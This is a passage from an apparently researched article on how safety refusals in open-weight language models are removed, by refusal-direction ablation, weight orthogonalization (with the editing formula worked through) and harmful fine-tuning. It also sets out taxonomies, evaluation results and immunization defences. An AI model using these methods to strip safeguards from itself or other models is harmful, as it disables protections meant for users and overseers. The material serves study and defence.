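where *r̂* · *x* measures how far *x* extends along *r̂*. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *r̂* is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request that produces the activation (5, 5) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along *r̂*. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *r̂*. A harmless request at (2, 0) extends only 1.2 units along *r̂*, and ends up at (1.28, −0.96).

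After the subtraction, neither activation has any component along *r̂*, so later layers can't use that direction to tell the two requests apart. This removes half the dimensions of a two-dimensional activation, but only one of several thousand in a larger one, which helps to explain how a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its abilities.

### Why an edit to the weights does the same thing

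The attacker can make the same change permanent. A component that contributes to the running list multiplies its own input *t* by a matrix of weights *W*, and adds the product *Wt*. *Weight orthogonalization* changes the matrix once:

*W*′ = *W* − *r̂* *r̂*ᵀ*W*

This removes the part of every column of *W* that lies along *r̂*, so the component can no longer write in that direction, whatever the input.

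Suppose the activation is the cleaned (0.8, −0.6) from the example and the next component adds (2, 1). With ablation at run time, the sum is (2.8, 0.4), which extends 2 units along *r̂*, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.6, −1.2). With edited weights, the edit has removed the component's 2 units along *r̂*, so it adds (0.8, −0.6) instead of (2, 1). The sum is again (1.6, −1.2).

Editing the weights has the same effect as ablation at run time because removing the direction from a sum gives the same result as removing it from each part and then adding, and removing it a second time changes nothing. This holds only if the edit covers every component that writes to the list, including the one that first turns tokens into numbers. Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence in general, so their results for ablation at run time also apply to the edited model, which runs like any other copy.

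### What happened to refusals and abilities

The study covered 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. One test used the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, which range from malware to disinformation. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. With ablation, the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

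The second measure is needed because an answer without a refusal phrase may still be harmless. For example, when the researchers asked an edited Llama-3-70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round.

When they instead added *r* to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. This is evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

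A further test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
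| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and the edited Llama 2 models still refused most requests with it. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, but the result suggests that one direction didn't account for everything that made Llama 2 refuse. The prompt's wording can't fully explain the refusals, since the edited Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of the requests when the researchers gave it the same prompt.

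General ability declined only slightly. Scores fell by less than 1% on average, excluding TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Llama-3-70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

Every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a truthful answer has to dispute the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3-8B corrected the premise, while the edited model speculated about the government's motives.

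Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of the edit at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. *Badllama 3* removed refusals by fine-tuning for less than $2.50, so the edit is not clearly cheaper, but it requires only harmful requests, without sample answers to them. In a direct comparison on Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning was slightly more thorough, leaving 8% of answers safe compared with 15% for the edit, but it required assembling 243 harmful requests with suitable answers.

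They also found the refusal direction in the base versions of four models, which had no chat training. Harmful text moved the base models' activations along this direction much as it did in the chat models. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to something the models had already learned to represent. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. It may also explain why such a small edit can undo safety training.

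### One direction or several

Later work has complicated the picture of a single direction, and some of it weakens the practical claim as well.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of means. They kept the weights fixed and adjusted only the direction, so that adding it would cause refusals and ablating it would remove them, with little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found *cones* of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic directions in any positive proportions.

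Removing one direction in an early layer may weaken another in later layers, even if the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that can each be removed while leaving the others' presence in the activations nearly unchanged. They found several, each weaker than the one before, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together bypassed refusals more often than removing the difference of means. This suggests that refusal has several partly separate mechanisms, although the researchers trained all the directions towards the same sample answers, which may limit how different the directions can be.

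*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also describes several directions, but these point almost the same way. According to the paper, refusal occupies a continuous region of the activation space, and any single direction captures only part of it.

Models refuse requests for reasons other than danger, for instance because a request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The directions differed considerably, but adding any of them made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the models refused.

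Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing the direction for ordinary safety refusals reversed only 12.5% of Qwen's refusals on a common pool of requests, 14.1% of Llama's and 1.8% of Gemma's. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. So removing one direction could still reverse most refusals, provided that the requests used to compute it were varied enough. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety-style refusals and left many of the other kinds in place. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma, unless the two tests used rather different requests.

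Removing refusal also does not necessarily remove a model's internal representation of harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

The clearest exception so far to the single-direction account is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested directions taken from three places in the model's processing. Using the direction from the end of the request turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and using the one from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Using a third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model's output incoherent.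 The failure of these single directions doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20B would withstand other edits or fine-tuning.

The loss of capability also varies between models. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that one method lowered Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by 18.81 points, more than ten times the measurement error, but many of the other changes were too small to interpret with confidence. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent releases from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors and found that the newer models were "not uniformly" harder to edit.

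### Where direct edits fall in the taxonomy

Under the 2006 definition, a causative attack alters the training process through influence over the training data. An attacker who removes a refusal direction uses harmful and harmless instructions to compute the two averages, but no training algorithm learns from those instructions. The looser 2006 commentary, which refers only to some control over the learner's training, doesn't obviously cover the edit either, because training had finished before the attacker obtained the weights.

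The edit meets the literal condition for an exploratory attack, because it leaves the training process alone, but only its first step matches what the definition says exploratory attackers do. They use techniques such as offline analysis "to discover information", and Barreno and colleagues add that this information concerns the state of the learner. Finding the refusal direction fits this description well, because the attacker runs the model, records its activations and learns something about how it works. Subtracting the direction does not fit, because it changes the model without discovering anything.

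The 2011 version rules it out more firmly. Huang and colleagues write that the exploratory attacker "does not influence the learned classifier" but can send it new inputs and perhaps observe its decisions. Overwriting the weights directly influences what the model has learned. In the notation of their game, the attacker waits until learning has produced *f* and then replaces it with a different function *f*′, a move the game does not include.

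Calling the edit a kind of training might preserve the two-way division, but it would remove the contrast that the definitions relied on, between a learner that the defender trains and data that an outsider contaminates. The edit does resemble training, since it starts from two labelled sets of examples, and the method of Wollschläger and colleagues uses gradient descent. The low-rank adapters described earlier change a matrix to *W* + *BA*, and orthogonalization has exactly this form if *B* is the single column −*r̂* and *A* is the single row *r̂*ᵀ*W*. In principle, then, fine-tuning could arrive at the same altered matrix, and nobody who saw only the finished weights could tell which method the attacker had used.

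An attacker can also suppress the refusal direction through the input. Arditi and colleagues examined a near-gibberish string that made Qwen 1.8B comply when appended to a harmful request. With the string added, the refusal direction was almost as weak in the activations as it was for harmless requests. Sending such a string is an exploratory attack in the 2011 taxonomy, because the attacker supplies an input and leaves *f* unchanged. The taxonomy classifies attacks by how the attacker gains influence, so it covers suppressing the direction through the input but not deleting it from the weights.

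Attacks are also hard to sort by when they happen. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) calls abliteration an "inference-time" attack, meaning one made while the model is in use, although the paper's own version edits the weights permanently. Because of the equivalence that Arditi and colleagues proved, the same change can be made before the model runs or while it runs.

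Experiments by Kuo and colleagues show that the difference between training and editing matters to defenders. They tested two safeguards designed to withstand malicious fine-tuning. With the first, SEAM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to between 0% and 2% of the requests on three benchmarks before the edit, and to between 73% and 96% afterwards. The figures after the edit favor the attacker, because they count a success if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on a request. A single variant picked at random succeeded only 4% or 5% of the time. The other safeguard, TAR, generally held up better, though the paper's tables give two figures, 33% and 77%, for what appears to be the same test.

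### Bit flips and other hardware faults

Security researchers altered weights directly for years before anyone applied the idea to refusals. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a memory fault can turn a 0 into a 1. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit changes a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Attackers can cause such faults on purpose. In a *Rowhammer* attack, for example, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, even though it has no permission to write to them.

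*Fault Injection Attack on Deep Neural Network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to image classifiers and studied how changes to the stored parameters could make a network misclassify an input of the attacker's choice. Later work on *bit-flip attacks* looked for the few bits whose corruption would reduce a network's accuracy most.

These attacks don't fit the influence axis either, since the attacker changes the learned classifier without contaminating any training data. In other respects they resemble the attacks the Berkeley group had in mind. A defender trains the network, runs it and relies on its answers. Causing one chosen misclassification can be an integrity violation, and making the network useless is an availability violation. The attacker also has to gain access to the defender's machine, which is an intrusion in the vocabulary of 2006.

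Someone who edits a downloaded language model doesn't need to cause a hardware fault or have access to anyone else's hardware. They can change as many weights as they like, and only they rely on the altered copy. If an intruder made the same edit to the copy on a company's server, it would look much more like a bit-flip attack, because the company and its customers would be relying on a model that someone else had changed.

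## The case that this is a causative attack

Fine-tuning through a provider's API fits the Berkeley taxonomy much better than directly editing the weights does, because the customer works through training data. When a customer uploads ten harmful examples, the provider's own training turns a model that refuses into one that complies. This meets the 2006 definition of a causative attack in both means and effect, so on this view no new category is needed.

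The obvious difference from the attack on SpamBayes is that a fine-tuning customer can supply the whole dataset. But none of the Berkeley definitions mentions what fraction of the data an attacker controls. Huang, Joseph and colleagues introduce the fraction later, when they discuss what particular attackers can do. They describe influence "ranging from arbitrary control over some fraction of training instances" to a bias in how the data is produced, and add that the details depend largely on the application. On this reading, the contamination fraction measures how strong a causative attacker is, and a customer who controls all the data is a very strong causative attacker.

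A defender of the view can also dispute that the customer controls all the training data. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the developer has already trained on other data, so ten examples are a tiny share of all the data that shaped the final model. SpamBayes also had an initial training set before the attack mail arrived. Counting this way is generous to the defender, since the last examples a model sees can affect it far more than their number suggests, but the definition doesn't rule it out.

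### Who describes it as poisoning

Recent papers usually say "poisoning" where the Berkeley group said "causative". *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) lists malicious fine-tuning as one of three data-poisoning threats. The other two are careless selection of training data and harmful text that somebody plants on the web for AI companies to collect. The paper classes malicious fine-tuning as "data injection". In its example, the attacker mixes harmful items with passages from books to get past the provider's moderation, and at most 2% of the 5,000 items are harmful.

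Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by whether the attacker uses data or a model, and whether the target is data or a model. Poisoning and harmful fine-tuning both fall in the data-to-model class because both inject malicious samples into training. But that class also includes jailbreaks, which don't change the model's weights and would count as exploratory under the 2006 taxonomy. Because the class is broader than the causative category, it only partly supports the view that harmful fine-tuning is a causative attack.

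*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest statement of the threat model. Its lead author is not the Huang of the 2011 paper. Users choose the data they upload but "have no control over the fine-tuning process" or its settings. The provider controls both and may filter or change the data. A share *p* of the upload is harmful, and the other 1 − *p* is ordinary material for the user's task.

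Later papers on defences use nearly the same threat model. In *Antibody* (2026), the attack surface is the user's dataset, and the provider has full control over fine-tuning. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) lets the attacker set both the proportion and the content of the harmful data, and notes that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model's architecture or weights. Apart from the size of the attacker's share of the data, this is the same as the 2011 game, in which the defender picks *H*, runs it and holds *f*. Real services can differ slightly. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, OpenAI's API let them choose the number of passes through the data, which is a small part of *H*.

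Some researchers define fine-tuning attacks more broadly than data poisoning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* defines a fine-tuning attack as one that manipulates the dataset, the changes to the weights, the adapters or the training interface. According to the survey, data manipulation is the most common assumption in the literature, but somebody who publishes a tampered adapter can attack the people who download it without touching their training data.

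### Harmful fine-tuning on the three axes

Fine-tuning through an API easily counts as causative on the influence axis, at least when the customer means harm. The case of a developer who uploads harmless data and loses the safeguards by accident is harder to classify. Huang, Hu and colleagues include it as the special case *p* = 0, and they call users who upload harmful material without noticing "unintentional attackers". But an attack in the Berkeley sense must have a target, and a developer who only wants a better chatbot doesn't have one.

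Integrity is the best match on the axis of security violations. A safety-trained model sorts requests into those it answers and those it refuses, somewhat as an intrusion detector sorts events, so a harmful request that gets an answer is a false negative. The comparison becomes forced when we try to define the error. The 2011 game needs a true label for each input, but with a fine-tuned model the provider and the customer disagree about what the right output is, and the harm lies in the content of the answer. *SoK*, a 2018 survey of machine learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by counting as an integrity attack anything that induces outputs or behaviours of the adversary's choosing.

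An availability attack is also possible. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* lists excessive refusal of harmless requests among attackers' aims, and a model that does this resembles the spam filter that junked legitimate mail. A customer who did this to their own fine-tuned model would mostly inconvenience themselves, so the attacker would have to target a model that somebody else uses, for example by planting bad examples in a dataset that an honest developer later uploads.

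The attack's specificity depends on the fine-tuning data. Training on a few harmful examples also weakens refusals of unrelated requests, so the ordinary attack is indiscriminate. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave mainly when a request contained a secret phrase. That attack is closer to targeted, although the phrase picks out a whole class of requests and the Berkeley definition covers one point or a few. The usual case therefore counts as an indiscriminate causative integrity attack. It fits most naturally on the influence axis and needs the most interpretation on the security axis.

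### Attackers who already controlled the training

Years before fine-tuning APIs for language models existed, researchers had widened the attacker's role beyond tampering with data and had treated the result as a continuation of poisoning. This supports counting direct changes to the weights as causative attacks, even though they would seem to fall outside a category limited to data.

*BadNets*, the 2017 study of outsourced training, cites the 2011 taxonomy and contrasts its setting with earlier research on poisoning, which typically assumed that the attacker influenced a fixed proportion of the data and could not change the training algorithm. The paper argues that this assumption was sensible for models cheap enough for users to train themselves. When users pay others to train expensive networks, the trainer can even set the returned weights by hand, which is the same kind of act as deleting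 a refusal direction from a downloaded model.

*BadNets* drops the assumption that the learner is trusted, but its attack still deceives a victim. The user tests the returned network on held-out data and accepts it only if it is accurate enough, so the attacker has to hide a fault in a network that passes the test. In one experiment, a road-sign detector learned to respond to a sticker on a sign, with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy on ordinary images. The paper also covers a user who unwittingly downloads a malicious model and retrains it. A detector for American signs that was retrained on Swedish ones still lost 25% of its accuracy on average when the trigger was present.

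By the following year, a general taxonomy of attacks included control of training. In it, Papernot and colleagues rank attackers on the training phase from weakest to strongest: those who can read the data, inject samples, modify existing samples, or tamper with the learning algorithm. They call the last ability *logic corruption* and say that whoever has it controls the model. They treat poisoning and control of the algorithm as degrees of the same thing, which is close to what someone defending the causative label needs to show.

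*Federated learning* divides control of training among many participants. Each one trains a copy of a shared model on its own device and sends the resulting change in the weights to a server, which combines the changes. A malicious participant can send any change, whether or not training produced it. If the server takes a plain average over ten participants, an attacker who wants to shift the weights by *d* can send 10*d*, and the average will contain the full *d*. This is often called model poisoning, a term the US standards agency NIST also uses. The attacker corrupts one share of the training, and the victims are the server and the honest participants, who all receive the combined model.

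An earlier, related attack relied only on poisoned data. *BadNets* describes a 2016 experiment by Shen and colleagues on collaborative learning, in which many users send disguised features of their data to a central classifier. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data made the classifier mislabel a chosen class 99% of the time, though a check on held-out data would probably have exposed the damage. Huang, Hu and colleagues report that researchers have since studied harmful fine-tuning in federated learning.

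The table sets these cases beside the two that are in dispute.

| Setting | Who runs the training | What the attacker can change | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Defender | Part of the training data | Defender |
| *BadNets* | Attacker | Data, settings and finished weights | A deceived customer |
| Federated learning | All participants | Their own data and their own update | All participants |
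| Fine-tuning API | Provider | The fine-tuning data | Usually the attacker |
| Downloaded weights | Attacker | Everything after release | Usually the attacker |

The precedents show that "causative" can extend to an attacker who runs the training. In each of them, though, someone else relies on the corrupted model, so they don't show that the term can also extend to an attacker who uses the model.

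### Objections and replies

The definition of a causative attack requires influence over training and doesn't mention deception, so fine-tuning away a model's refusals can qualify even though it is hard to say who has been deceived when the customer knows what the model has become and wants it that way. A stronger argument is that the provider is the victim. Huang, Hu and colleagues describe the provider's goal as teaching the model the customer's legitimate task while keeping its safety training intact, and the attacker defeats that goal. When the attacker disguises the data to get past moderation, the provider is also deceived in the ordinary sense.

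Huang, Hu and colleagues also suggest a motive that would make the provider the intended target. A malicious customer might fine-tune a model, draw harmful answers from it and use them to get the provider into legal trouble. The provider could not deny responsibility, because the answers come from its own server. In their survey, they even count this against attacks that hide harmful material in a code, because coded answers would make poor evidence in a lawsuit. The motive seems strained, since people who want harmful answers have a simpler reason to remove refusals, and Huang, Hu and colleagues themselves consider accidental uploads more common than hostile ones. The point about responsibility is stronger because it holds whatever the customer wants. *Surgery* (2026), another paper on defences, likewise places complete responsibility for safety on the provider that hosts the model.

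The next objection is that poison normally hides among other people's honest data. The defence papers do assume a mixture of harmful and benign samples, and *Surgery* even assumes that the two can't be separated, but this doesn't necessarily meet the objection, because the benign samples may also come from the attacker. In the 2011 insertion model, the honest emails come from people the attacker doesn't control, and the contamination fraction limits the attacker. In *Adaptive Defense*, the attacker chooses the corresponding fraction, *p*, so it isn't a limit, and any harmless samples are there because the attacker found them useful. The provider can count only on its own honest data. Most of these papers assume that it keeps a set of harmful requests paired with safe answers, which it can add to the customer's upload. This restores a kind of mixture, but whether it also restores the old guarantees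 about limited contamination is a separate, mathematical question.

The third and more serious difficulty is that when somebody downloads the weights and trains them at home, the defender has no training process left to corrupt. A supporter of the causative reading can cite the looser commentary of 2006 and logic corruption. Both cover retraining, but no defender depends on the retrained copy.

Huang, Hu and colleagues largely concede this. They study fine-tuning services because it is unclear why attackers would want to "attack their own model", or why the original provider should worry if they did. They add that a user could present any unsafe model as a fine-tuned version of the provider's release, and no defence built into the release could prevent that. In an appendix, they still treat open models as an attack surface and propose that users might strip a model's safeguards to blame its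 publisher. This is the same framing motive, but it is weaker here because the publisher no longer runs the model. The causative label is therefore best supported for hosted fine-tuning, and its own advocates hesitate to apply it to downloaded weights.

### The defences that come with the label

Classifying hosted fine-tuning as a causative attack points the provider to a set of existing defenses, most of which the Berkeley group tried on spam filters. The provider can screen the data before training, using either a moderation model, though such models are imperfect, or a method closer to the older ones. Seal, which Huang, Hu and colleagues review, looks for the samples that most reduce safety after fine-tuning and removes them, much like the screening method for SpamBayes.

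The provider can also make training itself more robust. Some methods hold the model close to its original behaviour, as Qi and colleagues did with the opening tokens of an answer. Others mix in safety examples. *Adaptive Defense* estimates how safe each of the customer's samples is and gives the suspect ones less weight, rather than simply keeping or rejecting each one. All these methods have to keep the model safe while still letting it learn what the customer paid for. The screened spam filter involved a similar trade-off.

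The provider can inspect a fine-tuned model before giving the customer access. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI tested their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, detected harmful behaviour and disabled them, but had no such check for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. However, a model with a hidden trigger, like those in *BadNets*, can pass any test that leaves the trigger out. The provider could instead repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning job, but according to Huang, Hu and colleagues this is usually considered too expensive, and it may undo the customisation.

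The label also encourages providers to look for bad samples, although sometimes the dataset has none. Huang, Hu and colleagues expect filtering to work better against harmful data than against harmless data that weakens safeguards. Methods that limit how much training changes the model, or repair the model afterwards, don't depend on finding bad samples, so they may suit both cases.

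## The case that this is a new category of attack

The causative label suits a customer who uploads training data but is a poor fit for someone who holds the weights, so supporters of a new category think this case needs a separate heading. Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it, attach an adapter that a stranger trained, subtract the refusal direction while the model runs, or make a one-time edit to the weight matrices. Only fine-tuning requires them to supply training data. All four require write access to the model, which NIST calls "model control". Neither a data poisoner nor someone who sends queries can replace the model's function *f* with one of their choosing.

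Defenders have a practical reason to group these methods, because an attacker with write access can try all of them and keep whichever works. Kuo, Smith and Yadav, for instance, used abliteration to get past SEAM, a safeguard against malicious fine-tuning. A developer who classed fine-tuning as poisoning and abliteration as something else might test for only one of them.

The view also depends on what the attacker wants. The Berkeley attacker wants a classifier to make a mistake, while a person who strips out refusals wants the model to do something it can already do but its developer trained it not to do. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) adds a contrast in timing and secrecy. An attacker who plants a backdoor acts before the model's release and has to hide the trigger, while one who writes adversarial inputs acts after release, when the model is in use. Harmful fine-tuning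 happens after release too, but it involves training the model, and the attacker has nobody to hide it from. The contrast is clearer for downloaded weights than for a fine-tuning API, where the customer may have to get past moderation.

### Model tampering as a defined class

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) named this class *model tampering* attacks and defined them as adversarial modifications to a model's weights or internal activations. They distinguished these from *input-space* attacks, which change only the input text.

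Their main experiment tested *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks used prompts, and six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

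The table shows the percentage of questions that the best version from four of the methods answered correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
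| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

In tests that used only prompts, representation rerouting seemed to have removed nearly everything it was meant to remove, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. TAR held up much better, but its models had little ability left to protect. They could barely hold a conversation, and they scored 0.12 on a fluency test on which the original model scored 0.78.

Recovery was also quick. A single gradient step on biology text without hazardous content raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. Even 50 steps take little computation compared with one of their automated prompt searches, which required running the model at least 5,120 times.

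The single-step result helps the case for a new category. The attacker recovered suppressed knowledge without any harmful data, so "contamination" describes the attack poorly.

### Why evaluators tamper with models

Evaluators usually test a model for dangerous behaviour by searching for prompts that bring it out. They can't try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. However long they search, they learn only that the model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as the worst they have found.

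Tampering with a model may let evaluators err toward overestimating the success of input-space attacks rather than underestimating it. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the best input-space attack with the more successful of LoRA and full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. For a harder test, team members at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a prompt attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

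A few training steps probably can't teach a model much biology, so a large recovery of that knowledge suggests that unlearning had only hidden it. An untried prompt may reach it too. Tampering tests are therefore informative even about a model whose weights nobody outside the company will ever hold, provided the company or an evaluator can run them. Che and colleagues compare this testing to designing a building for several times the load it is likely to carry.

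Gentler kinds of tampering were better for prediction. Perturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text each tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. When the researchers predicted a model's worst result under prompting from the results of four attacks, including tampering among the four raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

The upper estimate is an observed pattern and may not hold for the next prompt attack. All 65 models descend from one Llama model, and many are successive versions from the same training run, so they are far from 65 independent tests. The results also carried over poorly to the Institute's own biology evaluation. After controlling for models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores, the results of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio were of little use in predicting performance on that evaluation. In a smaller experiment on nine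 models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation.

The argument is simpler for open-weight models because users can tamper with them. Even so, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. As far as its researchers knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

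### Making the attacker start from scratch

If write access defines the attacker, a defender needs a way to measure how much modification a model can withstand. The contamination fraction can't provide this, because someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model controls all the new data. The fraction is therefore 1 for a hobbyist and for a government alike, and someone who edits the weights by hand may use no training data at all. Attackers differ in how much data, computing power and skill they have.

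Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed measuring defences by these costs. They assume that the weights of powerful models will eventually get out, as Llama's did when someone leaked them despite Meta's restricted-access policy. A developer trains a *self-destructing model* to stay useful for intended tasks but be hard to adapt to a chosen harmful one. Ideally, starting from the released model would give an attacker no advantage over starting from random weights.

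They define one measure for attackers who are short of data. For *n* examples of the harmful task, it is

benefit(*n*) = max *M*(*a*(θ, *Dₙ*)) − max *M*(*a*(θ₀, *Dₙ*))

Here θ is the released model's weights, θ₀ is a set of random weights, *Dₙ* is the attacker's dataset, and *M* measures performance. The attacker tries many ways *a* of adapting each model and keeps the best. If the attacker can use 50 examples to reach 80% accuracy with the released model and 60% with a random one, the benefit of the release is 20 percentage points. The defender wants this benefit to be zero or less.

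When data is plentiful, even a random model may learn the task eventually, so the other measure fixes the performance and compares the computing needed to reach it:

saving(*p*) = *C*(θ₀, *p*) − *C*(θ, *p*)

where *C* is the cost of reaching performance *p*, counted in arithmetic operations, training steps or hours. Again the ideal saving is zero or less.

To build such a model, Henderson and colleagues simulated the attack during training. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that this fine-tuning works poorly, while preserving performance on the intended task. They tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies with gendered pronouns removed. The intended task was identifying the person's profession, and the harmful task was identifying their gender.

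The attacker could then run 50 trials with different training settings. Fine-tuning the protected model on the gender task worked about as well as training a randomly initialized one, at every amount of data tested. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for this result, even though the real attack ran for up to 1,000. An older method, which removes information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect. The demonstration was small, blocked a single task, and measured only how much data an attacker would need.

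### The four immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out the conditions a defended language model would have to meet. The attacker has too few training steps to train a comparable model from scratch. The defender chooses a measure of harm *h* and a limit φ, such as the model's harmfulness before any attack.

*Resistance* is strong if *h* stays at or below φ however many steps the attacker takes, and weak if crossing φ takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. According to the paper, establishing strong resistance will probably take a theoretical argument, since no experiment can run forever. It suggests cryptographic locks on the weights as one approach.

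*Stability* means the immunized model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Without it, a developer could satisfy the resistance condition by releasing a broken model.

*Generalization* is necessary because the defender won't have the attacker's dataset. The defence has to hold against new examples of the same kind of harm and, in a harder version, against different kinds of harm. For example, a defence built with toxic text would also have to hold against fine-tuning on answers to dangerous questions.

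*Trainability* means people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. The paper treats trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can train is still protected from harmful training. But honest users of such a model would have a good reason to find and publish a way round the defence.

A demonstration in the same paper shows why resistance alone isn't enough. With a simple defence, Llama-2-7b-chat was no more harmful after 75 steps of harmful training than before. But its answers had degenerated into strings of stray words, and it couldn't learn a harmless task either. The attack still succeeded with a higher learning rate, which makes larger changes to the model at each step.

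### What a training step is worth

Later work tries to derive the number of steps from the shape of the loss. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) defines immunity for simple linear models. Learning the harmful task from the immunized model has to be harder than learning it directly from the raw inputs, which resembles the comparison with random weights. The approach relies on the *condition number* κ, the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. For a well-behaved loss and a suitable step size, the squared distance to the best weights after *t* steps is at most

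(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × the squared distance at the start

With κ = 10, 100 steps bring this limit below 0.003% of its starting value. With κ = 1,000, it is still about 90%.

The formula gives only an upper limit, though, and the attack can be much faster. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and add a second requirement, that the harmful loss be nearly flat around the released weights so that early training steps achieve little. They assume an attacker who can choose the training settings within a fixed budget.

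The number of gradient steps is also an unreliable unit. Suppose a model's output depends only on the product of two weights. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but a small gradient step changes the product by an amount proportional to the sum of the squares of the two weights. That sum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so a step with the same learning rate changes the product about 50 times as much for the second pair.

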